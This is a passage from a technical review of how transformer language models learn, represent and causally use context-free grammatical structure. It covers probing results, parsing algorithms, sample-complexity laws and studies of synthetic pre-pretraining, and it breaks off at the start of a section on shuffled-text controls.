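Models trained only on clean text handled errors in the prompt poorly. When Allen-Zhu and Li corrupted about 15 per cent of a prompt's tokens, these models continued it correctly only about 30 per cent of the time. Adding corrupted strings to the training data raised this to between 60 and 82 per cent, depending on the type of corruption.

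### A linear probe with access to every position

The models saw only strings in training, never trees. To find out whether their last-layer representations contain the trees anyway, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a probe to name the nonterminal above each token at each of five levels. The right answer can depend on tokens far away on either side, so the probe needs access to the whole string. For 300 tokens with 768 numbers each, that means 230,400 inputs, too many to learn a separate weight for each. The probe therefore shares its weights across positions:

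Gᵢ(x) = Σᵣ Σₖ wᵣ(i, k) × fᵣ(Eₖ(x))

Here Eₖ(x) is the representation at position k of string x, and fᵣ is a linear function that turns it into one score per nonterminal. The probe has 16 such functions, called heads. The weight wᵣ(i, k) determines how much position k counts when the probe labels position i:

wᵣ(i, k) = exp(pᵣ(i) · pᵣ(k)) / Σₘ exp(pᵣ(i) · pᵣ(m))

The vectors pᵣ(i) belong to the probe, which learns one per head for each position.

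This resembles attention in a transformer, except that the probe's weights depend only on the two positions, not on the text. Once trained, they are the same for every string, so Gᵢ is a fixed weighted sum of activations. A probe with ordinary attention could do some of the parsing itself by searching for the ends of phrases and reading from there, which a linear probe can't do. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained and tested the probe on freshly generated strings, so it could not succeed by memorising examples.

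For cfg3f, the probe predicted the correct nonterminal for the following percentages of tokens. Level 1 is directly above the tokens and level 5 is directly below the root.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2 with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
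| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

The evidence of learning is strongest in the middle of the tree. Training raised the probe's accuracy on standard GPT-2 by about 50 percentage points at level 3, but by only 17 at level 5. A level-5 phrase covers about a hundred tokens, so its rough location is fairly predictable, which probably explains why the probe does well at that level even on an untrained network.

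DeBERTa, a masked-word model that fills in blanks as BERT does, matched or beat the left-to-right models on the lower levels of the tree but fell behind near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a blank can usually be filled from the nearest 20 or so tokens, so working out the largest phrases helps little in training. They didn't test this explanation separately.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so their results don't show how much accuracy would vary between training runs. They did repeat the probing on five grammars from another family, in which some rules have a single symbol on the right and the trees are uneven. The probe recovered the nonterminals there too.

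### Phrases are readable where they end

Reading every position helps the probe but does not show where the information is, so Allen-Zhu and Li restricted the probe to the representation at position i, or to i and its two immediate neighbours. The restricted probe could still accurately identify a phrase's nonterminal if the phrase ended at i.

A left-to-right model can't generally identify a phrase at its first token, because the tokens that would identify it haven't appeared yet. Even at the last token, it may be unclear whether the phrase is complete until the next token appears, as with "ab" in the small handmade grammar, so it can help to let the probe read one position ahead. DeBERTa has access to the whole string from every position, yet it doesn't store the larger phrases at their ends.

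Naming a phrase at its end is useful only if the model also represents that the phrase ends there. A probe for phrase ends with access to all positions was 98 to 100 per cent accurate on standard GPT-2, and the restricted probe was also accurate. But only about one token in a hundred ends a level-5 phrase, so a probe that always answered "no" would be about 99 per cent accurate at that level. At level 5, the probe scored 99.7 per cent on the trained model and 99.4 per cent on the untrained one. The difference was larger at level 2, where the scores were 98.3 and 85.6 per cent.

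### Attention between phrase ends

Information stored at the end of one phrase is useful to later tokens only if attention carries it to them. Most of the variation in the models' attention depended simply on distance, with some heads favouring nearby tokens and others distant ones. Allen-Zhu and Li removed this effect by subtracting the average for each distance:

B(j → i) = A(j → i) − average of A over all pairs of tokens j − i positions apart

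A(j → i) is the share of attention that a head at position j gives to position i. If a head gives 5 per cent of its attention to a token 40 positions back, and tokens at that distance receive 2 per cent on average, B is the difference, 3 percentage points.

The remaining attention was higher on tokens at the ends of phrases and dropped sharply one position to either side. It was stronger when the attending token was also at a phrase end, and strongest between adjacent ends, for example from the end of one phrase to the end of the phrase just before it. Different layers showed this pattern for different levels of the tree.

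### The comparison with dynamic programming

Allen-Zhu and Li argue that these results together resemble dynamic programming. The yes-or-no version of the inside algorithm fills in a table whose entry D(i, j, X) is true if the nonterminal X can generate tokens i + 1 to j. In the string "abba", D(0, 2, A) and D(2, 4, B) are true because A can become "ab" and B can become "ba". The rule S → A B then makes D(0, 4, S) true.

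Suppose a transformer stores each entry at the last token of its phrase. The entry for A is then at token 2 and the entry for B at token 4. To compute the entry for S at token 4, the model has to retrieve the entry for A from token 2. Tokens 2 and 4 are adjacent phrase ends, and the extra attention is between tokens of this kind.

Generating text requires another table, of what can come next. If the first two tokens of "abba" form an A, the rule S → A B allows a B after them, provided that an S could start before token 1. To work out what can follow a finished phrase, the model therefore needs information from the position just before that phrase began. That position is the end of an earlier phrase, possibly one at a different level. The attention patterns also include links of this kind.

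Allen-Zhu and Li found that a linear function can read the nonterminals at phrase ends and that attention between these positions is higher than distance predicts. They go beyond these measurements to infer that the attention carries the nonterminals and that later computations combine them according to the grammar's rules. They consider it nearly impossible to identify the exact algorithm, because a dynamic program can fill in its table in exponentially many orders. They therefore looked only for features common to all versions.

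Allen-Zhu and Li didn't look for one common feature, the storage of alternatives, including phrases that later turn out to be wrong. Their probes tested only for phrases in the correct tree. They point out that the entries for these phrases are enough to certify a complete string as grammatical, but a left-to-right model cannot know in advance which entries those will be.

The variant with fixed attention weakens the part of the argument about attention. It can't attend more to phrase ends than to other tokens, yet the probe recovered the tree from it about as well as from any other model. So a transformer can store the tree without boundary attention, though boundary attention may make predictions more precise, since the best variant has a lower KL divergence.

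Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a more general reason for caution in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets, such as "([]{})". The textbook method is to keep a stack of open brackets, and a transformer imitating it might attend at each position to the most recent bracket still open. Wen and colleagues proved that many other attention patterns work equally well in a two-layer transformer, including completely uniform attention. Trained models with at least 97 per cent accuracy had very different patterns, which typically didn't resemble a stack. An attention pattern that fits an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the model runs it.

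### Masked-word models and the inside–outside algorithm

Probing for the intermediate quantities that a parsing algorithm computes would give more direct evidence. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) did this for the inside–outside algorithm, which combines the inside and outside probabilities described earlier. They proved that on text from a probabilistic grammar, the algorithm's output gives the best possible predictions of masked words, so training to fill in blanks rewards a model for approximating that output.

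They also proved that a transformer can run the algorithm on sentences of up to L words. Each of the first L layers handles stretches one word longer than the layer before, and about L more layers compute the outside probabilities. Each layer needs one attention head per nonterminal. For a grammar of English with 1,600 nonterminals and sentences of 25 words, the model would need about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and vectors of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers.

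An approximate version is much smaller. Zhao and colleagues kept only the 20 most common phrase types, along with 45 word classes, and compressed the calculations for the phrase types into 15 heads, so vectors of about 1,300 numbers are enough. On real English sentences, the F1 score falls from 78.8 to 71.3. This score combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds. The construction shows that a realistic number of heads could suffice, but it still needs about 50 layers, so it doesn't show the same for a realistic depth.

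Zhao and colleagues trained masked-word models on sentences from an English-like grammar. A linear probe recovered the sentences' trees from a 12-layer model with an F1 score of 71.3. Even with the true grammar, the inside–outside algorithm scored only 81.6. The same probing method scored below 41 on the model's input vectors, before any attention.

They then probed for the algorithm's estimate of how likely each stretch of words is to be a phrase. A linear probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with those estimates for two-word stretches and at 0.51 for ten-word stretches, where a small neural network probe reached 0.77. This tests for the algorithm more directly than probing for the correct tree does, because the probabilities also reflect alternative trees. But a model that represented only the most likely tree could also produce a substantial correlation, since phrases in that tree tend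 to have high probabilities.

### What transformers can express

Zhao and colleagues' construction needs more layers for longer sentences. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) constructed a left-to-right transformer whose depth depends on the grammar instead. For a grammar with d levels, it has d transformer blocks followed by 5d + 7 feedforward layers. Each block combines the symbols of one level into those of the next, as a bottom-up parser does, and each nonterminal has its own place in the vector where a linear probe could read it. The model gives almost no probability to tokens that can't come next, but it doesn't necessarily match the probabilities of those that can.

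Nandakumar and colleagues present this as a theoretical account of Allen-Zhu and Li's results, but it fits them only loosely. The theorem requires all rules for a nonterminal to have the same length, and in cfg3 the nonterminal 8 can become "1 2" or "3 1 1". Splitting such symbols in two could meet that requirement, but the construction also needs a separate attention head for every possible tree shape. If every phrase can have two or three parts, there are 12 shapes after two rounds of rewriting, 1,872 after three and more than 6 billion after four. Strings from cfg3 go through six rounds, and the trained models work with 12 heads per layer, so they must be using a method that needs far fewer heads.

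The heads in the construction also follow fixed positions because the assumed tree shape determines where the phrases are, whereas trained models have to infer this from the text. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't explain how training would produce such a solution, or how real models fit many features into relatively few dimensions.

Grammars without a depth limit are harder. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) is about deciding whether a string of any length belongs to a context-free language. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for every such language. Jerad and colleagues proved that a transformer can if it repeats some of its layers a number of times proportional to log N, where N is the string's length, and has on the order of N⁶ blank tokens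 as working space. For languages in which every string has only one tree, N³ blank tokens are enough, with somewhat more repetition. The impossibility result doesn't conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's findings, because cfg3 strings have a maximum length.

### Whether the models use what the probes find

The main objection to all of the probing results is that a probe can recover information the model doesn't use in its predictions. Allen-Zhu and Li partly answer this by showing that the tree is easier to recover from a trained network than from an untrained one. That would be strange if the tree were useless for prediction, but the model's later computations may still not depend on the information the probe recovers.

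Random labels test only whether a probe is too powerful. Zhao and colleagues assigned a random label to each word and trained their probes to predict it. At the ninth layer, their linear probe was 80 per cent accurate on the real labels, which describe the shape of the tree, and 60 per cent accurate on the random ones. On the input vectors, it was 61 per cent accurate on the real labels and 76 per cent accurate on the random ones. The tree information therefore came from the model's processing and not just from the probe. This check would be of little use for cfg3, because a probe would need to learn only three random labels, one for each token.

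Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information it stores about the tree, and Allen-Zhu and Li report no interventions on their models' activations. Other researchers have intervened on models trained on simpler languages, with mixed results.

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-block transformers on three probabilistic context-free grammars, for nested brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. They analyzed the models with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features. One feature in the arithmetic model was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the string. Forcing it to its maximum, to zero or to its negative maximum did not change how many expressions the model went on to generate. Changing a feature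 for adjectives in the English model similarly had no effect. The models may have held the same information in other features too, so these results are stronger evidence that the individual features had no causal role than that the models did not use the information.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, could read each bracket's nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing this information hardly affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by about one. Further interventions indicated that nesting depth still helps direct this attention. These results make attention between structurally related positions look more important than Wen and colleagues' work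 would suggest. However, the models had only two layers with one head each, and matching brackets requires retrieving a single earlier token, whereas parsing cfg3 requires combining several phrases.

An attention head that appears to track structure may make a model less likely to follow the correct rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes two kinds of head that tended to occur in models that had learned the correct nesting rule for brackets. When the researchers replaced all attention with uniform attention, the results indicated that one kind supported the rule and the other suppressed it.

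Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, studied one-layer transformers trained on strings that interleave several independent bracket sequences. Removing the main direction used by a probe for nesting depth reduced the share of strings with every prediction correct to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But Singh altered only the final vector before the output layer. A closing bracket is allowed only if a bracket of the same type is open, so this vector must contain information about depth for the predictions to be right. The experiment confirms that the output layer uses this information, but not that the model uses depth at any earlier step. Interleaved brackets can also cross, so these languages aren't context-free.

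In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed, rather than deleted, the information in BERT's representations about whether a word was inside a relative clause, such as "that the chemist fed". They left the rest of each representation unchanged. The model's predictions shifted in line with the rules of English agreement. The same method could test Allen-Zhu and Li's interpretation of the cfg3 models. A researcher would replace the nonterminal stored at the end of a phrase with another one and let the model continue. If the model uses the stored symbol as a parser would, its next-token probabilities should move to the values that the grammar gives for the substituted phrase, which can be calculated exactly.

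## How grammatical structure is learned, and whether it carries over to natural language

A model has to infer a grammar's tree from statistical patterns in its training strings. Probes and interventions on the trained model don't show how it learned that tree.

### Finding a hidden tree from correlations

Suppose the nonterminal X can become "ab" or "cd", and the nonterminal Y can become "ac" or "db". In a context-free grammar, the rest of the string depends on whether X or Y stands in a given position, but not on which pair of tokens it became. A learner that knows nothing about X and Y could still count how strings with each opening pair tend to end. With invented figures:

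| First two tokens | Strings ending in "a" | Strings ending in "b" |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 40% | 10% |
| cd | 40% | 10% |
| ac | 15% | 35% |
| db | 15% | 35% |

The rows for "ab" and "cd" match, so these pairs probably have the same parent. The learner can give them a common label, do the same for "ac" and "db", and then look for pairs of labels with matching statistics. Each repetition recovers another level of the tree.

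The percentages are noisy in a finite sample. If "ab" opens 100 strings, the 40 per cent figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a learner can distinguish it from 15 per cent but not from 38 per cent. Correlations weaken with distance in the tree, so a learner needs more text to find the higher levels.

### How much text each level takes

Cagnetta and colleagues calculated the amount of text for the Random Hierarchy Model, with its m rules per symbol, s symbols per rule and v symbols per level. The network's task is to predict the last token of a string from all the others. A correlation becomes detectable when it exceeds the sampling noise, whose variance shrinks in proportion to the number of training strings. To use structure ℓ levels up, a transformer needs about

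P_ℓ = v × m^(2ℓ+1) / (1 − f)

strings, where f = m / v^(s−1) is the share of all possible expansions that the rules use. A convolutional network needs only about v × m^(ℓ+2) / (1 − f). With v = 24, m = 6 and s = 2, f is 1/4. For strings of 16 tokens, the formulas give:

| ℓ | Stretch of text the network can use | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | last 4 tokens | 6,900 strings | 6,900 strings |
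| 2 | last 8 tokens | 249,000 strings | 41,000 strings |
| 3 | all 16 tokens | 9 million strings | 249,000 strings |

These figures leave out constant factors, so only their growth is meaningful. Each additional level multiplies the text a transformer needs by m² = 36. But this grammar generates about 1.1 × 10¹³ strings, so even 9 million strings are less than a millionth of the total. A learner that ignored the tree and memorised which contexts precede which tokens would need far more text.

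Convolutional networks learn faster than transformers because they apply the same weights at every position. Once they learn which pairs share a parent in one place, they can use this knowledge everywhere. A transformer appears to learn about distant pairs from their own, weaker correlations with the last token. To check this explanation, Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks with the same local connections as the convolutional networks but separate weights for each position. These networks learned as fast as the convolutional networks for the first two steps, then as slowly as the transformer.

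The transformers in these experiments had four attention layers and no MLPs. Their loss fell in steps, and each step ended near the lowest loss possible for a predictor that sees only the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens. The loss also fell at about the predicted rate for several values of v and m.

A network could lower its loss by memorising longer stretches of text, without representing any nonterminals. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by changing the trees of their input strings in two ways. They either replaced a nonterminal and everything below it, or kept the nonterminal and expanded it with a different rule. After each drop in loss, the last-layer representations were sensitive to a change of nonterminal at the newly learned level, but had become nearly insensitive to a change of rule. They therefore seem to encode the nonterminal but not which tokens it produced.

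### Grammars whose trees vary in shape

Parley and colleagues studied how networks learn the version of the Random Hierarchy Model that mixes two-symbol and three-symbol rules. The networks take a string as input and predict its root symbol.

They first designed an algorithm that infers the rules from examples:

1. Find the pairs of neighbouring tokens that correlate most strongly with the root symbol, and group pairs with matching correlations under a common parent.
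2. Do the same for triples, after subtracting the part of each correlation that comes from a pair inside the triple.
3. Use these rules to mark every stretch of text that could be a phrase, including false ones.
4. Repeat the process with the marked phrases in place of tokens.

Parley and colleagues proved that this recovers the rules if the vocabulary is large enough, because the false phrases then add very little to the correlations. The number of examples it needs is about

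P* = (2 / p₂²)^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

where L is the number of levels, m₂ and m₃ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol rules per symbol, and p₂ is the probability of using a two-symbol rule. If L = 3 and the rules use a fixed share of all possible expansions, P* grows with the fifth power of v. Doubling the vocabulary then takes 32 times as much data.

The formula is a conjecture for neural networks. Convolutional networks followed it at low, intermediate and high ambiguity. When Parley and colleagues divided the number of training examples by P*, the learning curves for different vocabularies coincided. Transformers followed it too, but the reported test covers only grammars with low ambiguity and two or three levels. The training examples also came with the root symbol as a label, which a language model never receives. Parley and colleagues expect the next token to play a similar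 role in language modelling, but they haven't worked out the corresponding law.

Both laws assume randomly chosen rules, which typically leave detectable correlations. Parley and colleagues cite earlier work on the Random Hierarchy Model in which choosing the rules specifically to remove the relevant correlations made learning virtually impossible. The laws therefore describe typical grammars of these kinds, and some context-free grammars may be much harder to learn.

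### Cutting correlations above a chosen level

The steps in the loss suggest that transformers learn a tree from the bottom up. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing the upper levels of a grammar. The strings are 16 tokens long, use four symbols, and come from a tree that branches in two at each of its four levels.

To filter the grammar at level k, they draw the symbols at that level independently of one another, given the root. Each symbol keeps the probability it had in the full grammar, and the levels below work as before. This preserves the structure within the block of tokens that each symbol generates, but blocks are related only through the root. The string has four blocks of four tokens at k = 2, blocks of two tokens at k = 3, and blocks of one token at k = 4. The full grammar is k = 0.

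Because the tree has a fixed shape, an exact algorithm can compute the best possible predictions for each value of k. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a transformer on 262,144 unfiltered strings to fill in a missing token. Throughout training, they compared its predictions with the best predictions for each filtered grammar. The transformer's predictions were closest at first to the best ones for k = 4, then to those for k = 3, and so on down to k = 0. So partway through training, it behaved as if the upper levels of the grammar didn't exist.

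Test accuracy shows the same pattern. On the task of naming the root, the transformer's accuracy on heavily filtered strings rose early in training and later fell. By then the transformer was relying on long-range correlations that those strings lacked.

The trained transformer nearly matched the exact probabilities, although it saw only the correct token in each case during training. It also came fairly close on strings of random symbols, which are very unlike its training data, so it had probably learned something close to the exact calculation. The main experiments used one randomly chosen grammar, but other grammars gave similar results.

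### Subgrammars that improve together

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, seem to have found the opposite. They divide a grammar into subgrammars, each containing a nonterminal and everything it can generate. The rules for noun phrases, for example, form a subgrammar of English. They proved that a model's total error is a sum of its errors on these parts. If the model predicts each subgrammar equally well whatever comes before it, the sum is

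KL(whole grammar) = p₁ × KL₁ + p₂ × KL₂ + … + pₙ × KLₙ

where KLᵢ is the model's divergence from the true probabilities on subgrammar i, and pᵢ is the probability that the subgrammar occurs. Without this assumption, each term becomes an average over the contexts in which the subgrammar can appear. The same formula applies to the subgrammars within each subgrammar.

In a very recursive grammar, a small error adds up to a large one because the model makes it many times per string. If expanding the start symbol S produces R new copies of S on average, the total error is the error from the other parts divided by 1 − R. For example, suppose S becomes "x" with probability p and "S and S" otherwise, so that R = 2(1 − p). The error is then multiplied by 1.25 at p = 0.9 and by 5 at p = 0.6.

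When Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers on handmade grammars, the error on every subgrammar fell at the same time, so the models did not master simple parts before complex ones. The formula doesn't imply this parallel learning, because it would also hold if a model learned the parts one by one. They proved that learning is parallel if training on one subgrammar never makes the model worse at another. They believe their models meet this condition because the models are large relative to the tiny grammars, but they haven't checked.

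Schulz and colleagues point to two differences between their experiments and the earlier work that found stages. Their grammars allow recursion, and their models predict every token instead of only the last one. They leave reconciling the results to future work. Predicting only the last token can't fully explain the stages, because Garnier-Brun and colleagues hid tokens at random positions and still found stages.

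The findings probably don't conflict, because they concern different ways of dividing up a grammar. The error on a subgrammar covers all the tokens in one kind of phrase, whether they depend on a nearby token or a distant one. A model could improve on noun phrases and verb phrases at the same rate and still learn short-range dependencies before long-range ones in both. If one subgrammar lies inside another, their errors also tend to fall together, because the larger one's error includes the smaller one's. Settling the matter would require tracking both subgrammars and dependency ranges in the same model.

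A model can also have low error on a recursive grammar without having fully learned the recursive rule. Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on nested parentheses and tested it on unusually long strings. Its predictions stayed accurate when the extra length came from repeating shallow brackets but got worse as the nesting deepened, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in every test.

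### Separating frequency from difficulty

If a model learns one feature of a language better than another, the first may be easier to learn or merely more common in the training text. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with probabilistic finite automata in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. Such an automaton generates a string by moving at random between a fixed set of states and writing a symbol at each move. It is simpler than a context-free grammar because it can't track unlimited nesting.

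The usual way to study the effect of frequency is to vary the automaton's probabilities, sample a corpus from each version, and compare how often a feature occurs with how well a model learns it. But changing the probabilities also changes other properties, such as the length of the strings. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues built a sampler that fixes the number of occurrences exactly and leaves the automaton as it is. At each state, the sampler works out how likely each possible number of further occurrences is, and adjusts the odds of the next move so that the total comes out right. This allows a comparison between two quantities:

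P(performance | the corpus contains N occurrences)

P(performance | do(the corpus contains N occurrences))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the number, so it no longer carries information about which automaton produced the corpus.

The two methods led to opposite conclusions for rare symbols in random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols. When the researchers set the number of times a symbol occurred, models predicted it better as that number rose. Under ordinary sampling, the error first rose with the number of occurrences, peaked at about 250, and then fell. The automata that rarely produced a given symbol were easier to learn for other reasons.

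The study is mainly about method, but one experiment compares how well models learn two features. Its automaton generates either strings of "a"s or strings with an odd number of "b"s. Recognising an odd number is the parity problem, which theory suggests is hard for transformers. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformer's error at the relevant state levelled off, while an LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. So more examples didn't overcome the transformer's difficulty, at least in corpora of 500 strings.

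Comparisons between context-free grammars have the same problem. The five main cfg3 grammars, for instance, all differ in string length, entropy and ambiguity, so lower accuracy on cfg3f than on cfg3b doesn't show which of these properties makes cfg3f harder.

### Hierarchical and linear rules

Sometimes the training text fits two rules equally well. English turns "The nurse does pet the dogs that do bark" into a question by moving "does" to the front. A learner could infer a hierarchical rule, that the main verb's auxiliary moves, or a linear rule, that the first auxiliary moves. The rules give different questions for "The nurse who doesn't sing does wait", where the linear rule produces "Doesn't the nurse who sing does wait?"

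In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sentences that fit both a linear and a hierarchical rule, then tested them on sentences that distinguish the two. A model that learned the linear rule scores 0 per cent on this test, and one that learned the hierarchical rule scores 100. The five tasks included questions in English and German, passives and verb agreement. Most had 100,000 training examples.

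The result depended on what the model had to predict. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives, such as producing only the question, choosing the right auxiliary from a list, and predicting every token of both sentences in order. Only the last of these, the objective of ordinary language models, led to high scores on all five tasks. Even so, scores for English questions averaged only about 75 per cent over five runs. Some runs reached 100 per cent and others scored much lower, so chance differences between runs also matter.

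The hierarchical rule often appeared long after the model was perfect on sentences like those in training. To study the interval, Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of the model's attention heads and left its other parameters unchanged. At one checkpoint, the full model scored 30 per cent. With one selection of heads, it scored 100 per cent. With another, it scored 0 per cent but was still perfect on sentences like those in training, so the model contained both rules. The linear rule could be found after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical rule after about 9,000, and both remained until the end of training.

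The method selects attention heads by their performance on a few test sentences, so it might create the rules it is supposed to find. Ahuja and colleagues tried it on untrained networks and found neither rule. When they added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the linear one. The method failed in models with one head per layer, although these scored about 70 per cent on average. Those models may implement the rules differently.

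Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference for hierarchy by simplicity. They wrote hierarchical and linear grammars for the agreement data and compared them by

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(grammar) × P(data | grammar)

where simpler grammars have a higher P(grammar). Taking −log₂ of the right-hand side gives the length of a two-part code in which the grammar is the model of the data. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when a hierarchical grammar scored better, and failed to learn it in a case where a linear grammar did. This would also explain why the objective matters. A linear rule is a short description of where one auxiliary goes, but it may be a poor basis for describing whole sentences. The evidence is a correlation over a few artificial datasets, however, and doesn't show that training carries out anything like this comparison.

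### Training on a formal language before natural text

Training a model on one part of an artificial grammar first can have lasting effects. Schulz and colleagues trained some models on one subgrammar before the full grammar. This could lower the final error of two-layer models, even though they spent less time on the full grammar, but the benefit disappeared with four layers. Models trained this way also had more similar attention layers across runs.

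Pre-pretraining applies the same idea to natural text. Researchers briefly train a model on synthetic data, then use the resulting parameters as the starting point for ordinary pretraining. Michael Hu and colleagues popularised the method in 2025 with k-Shuffle Dyck, a language that interleaves k types of bracket, so pairs of different types may cross, as in "([)]". They hoped a model would learn to track structure from the brackets and need less natural text to learn grammar.

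In their largest experiment, Hu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Training it on brackets first lowered its final loss by about 0.6 per cent, which corresponds to a drop in perplexity of about 2 per cent. They also reported gains on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

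Dan Lee, Seungwook Han and others reported a larger effect in 2026 with neural cellular automata, which are grids of symbols in which a randomly initialised network repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. Training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 164 million tokens of these grids lowered its perplexity by 5.7 per cent. Cellular automata have no grammar, so something other than grammar might be responsible. Also in 2026, Riazhskykh and colleagues reproduced the gain from brackets under the original conditions but didn't find it consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages.

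### Larger models and more text

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (September 2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested the method on models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Most runs had 500 steps of synthetic data followed by 10,000 steps (21 billion tokens) of natural text. They used four mixtures of natural text, some of which included code and mathematics.

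With k-Shuffle Dyck, the average score on ten general benchmarks rose by 0.8 percentage points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Replacing the synthetic data with 500 steps of extra natural text changed the averages by only −0.2 to +0.4 points, so longer training alone doesn't explain the gain. After 100 billion tokens, the 3-billion-parameter models were still 1.2 points ahead on one mixture and 1.6 on another. On the first mixture, the method saved at least 21 billion tokens of natural text. The gain at 7 billion parameters was smaller, averaging 0.6 points.

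Grammar did not improve in the same way. BLiMP scores rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, but the average gain was larger than its variation between checkpoints in only one. In the longer runs, BLiMP scores improved in only 4 of 14 comparisons, and one model finished 15.5 points behind its counterpart. Scores on a test of copying a list of nouns from earlier in the text improved more consistently, rising in all 12 combinations and by more than the variation between checkpoints in 7 of them.

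Yamaguchi and colleagues then compared four kinds of synthetic data at 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average change over the four text mixtures, relative to training on natural text alone:

| Synthetic data | General benchmarks (points) | BLiMP (points) | Loss on copying (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that identify each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
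| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates from a list | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

The three successful tasks all require the model to find a specific earlier position, such as an opening bracket or a cell in the previous grid. The fourth task, removing duplicates, only requires it to keep track of which symbols have appeared. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that pre-pretraining teaches long-range retrieval rather than grammar. This fits their results, but the four tasks differ in many other ways, and they trained most configurations only once. The researchers also can't explain why one of the text mixtures showed little or no benefit at 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

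Models with 3 billion parameters and no synthetic data averaged 79 per cent on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50, so the lack of a reliable gain from synthetic data doesn't mean that the models failed to learn grammar. Natural text may teach them enough grammar that training on brackets first makes little difference.

A month later, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, questioned whether the method is worth the computation it uses. In most of their experiments, every model received the same total amount of computation, so training on synthetic data left less for natural text. No synthetic dataset gave a lower loss on natural text than training on natural text alone. This was true even when only 100 million tokens of natural text were available and training on natural text alone meant repeating them. It was also true for a model with 881 million parameters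 trained on 50 billion tokens, 1 per cent of which were synthetic.

They also found that earlier gains depended on a model's random starting values. They repeated one of the cellular automata experiments, using a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens, and pre-pretraining improved perplexity by 5.4 per cent. They then reduced the spread of the starting values for the token vectors from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without synthetic data by 9 per cent and eliminated the advantage of pre-pretraining.

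Synthetic data helped when it was added to a very small amount of natural text. In a model with 336 million parameters, bracket data and cellular automata data each lowered the loss at 50 million and 100 million tokens of natural text, even with the best starting values, but the benefit was gone by 1 billion tokens.

One possible reason is forgetting. Stern and colleagues found that their models began to get worse at predicting the synthetic data as soon as natural text replaced it. Mixing a little synthetic data into every batch prevented this, but didn't significantly improve the models' predictions of natural text. A model may lose the ability to predict brackets and still keep something useful that it learned from them, so the decline is only indirect evidence that the benefit is lost.

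Neither study found a lasting, general improvement in grammar. Stern and colleagues' models mostly matched the overall BLiMP scores of models trained only on natural text, with gains on some constructions and losses on others. The studies disagree more about general ability. Yamaguchi and colleagues found benchmark gains at 1 billion parameters, while Stern and colleagues found none at 881 million with more text. The studies used different benchmarks, text and architectures, and Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting values. Repeating their runs with 3 billion parameters and several sets of starting values would test whether the gains depend on them.

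## What shuffling removes, and what models learn from shuffled text

Pre-pretraining adds artificial structure to a model's training, while shuffling removes structure from real sentences by changing the order of their words. Shuffled text is a popular control because it contains the same words as the original. But researchers shuffle text in several ways, which don't all remove the same things.

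### Kinds of shuffle

The examples below start from "the tall nurse feeds a woolly dog". Suppose a model's vocabulary has no token for "woolly", so the word becomes two tokens, "wool" and "ly".

| Shuffle | Example | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, before splitting words into tokens | dog tall a feeds the wool-ly nurse | The words and length of each sentence, and the pieces of each word side by side | Word order |
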